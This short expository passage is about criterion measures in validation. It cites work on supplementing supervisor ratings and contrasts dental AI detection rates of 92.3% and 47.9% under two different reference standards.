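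The second criterion should be a different kind of measure from the first. In *E Pluribus Unum?*, Cucina and Hayes (2024) argue that employers should supplement supervisors' ratings with work samples and tests of job knowledge. They also want criteria to reflect what supervisors agree on, which would remove individual supervisors' quirks but keep any mistake they all make. A second panel with the same training as the first has the same limitation.

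Alkhattab and Bokhary describe two evaluations of the same family of commercial AI tools for finding inflammation around the roots of teeth. The evaluations used different answer keys and got very different results. The AI caught 92.3% of cases when the answer key was two people's readings of the same X-rays the AI read, but only 47.9% when it was three-dimensional scans read by two specialists who hadn't seen the AI's results. The evaluations also differed in their patients and design, so the choice of answer key may not explain the whole gap.
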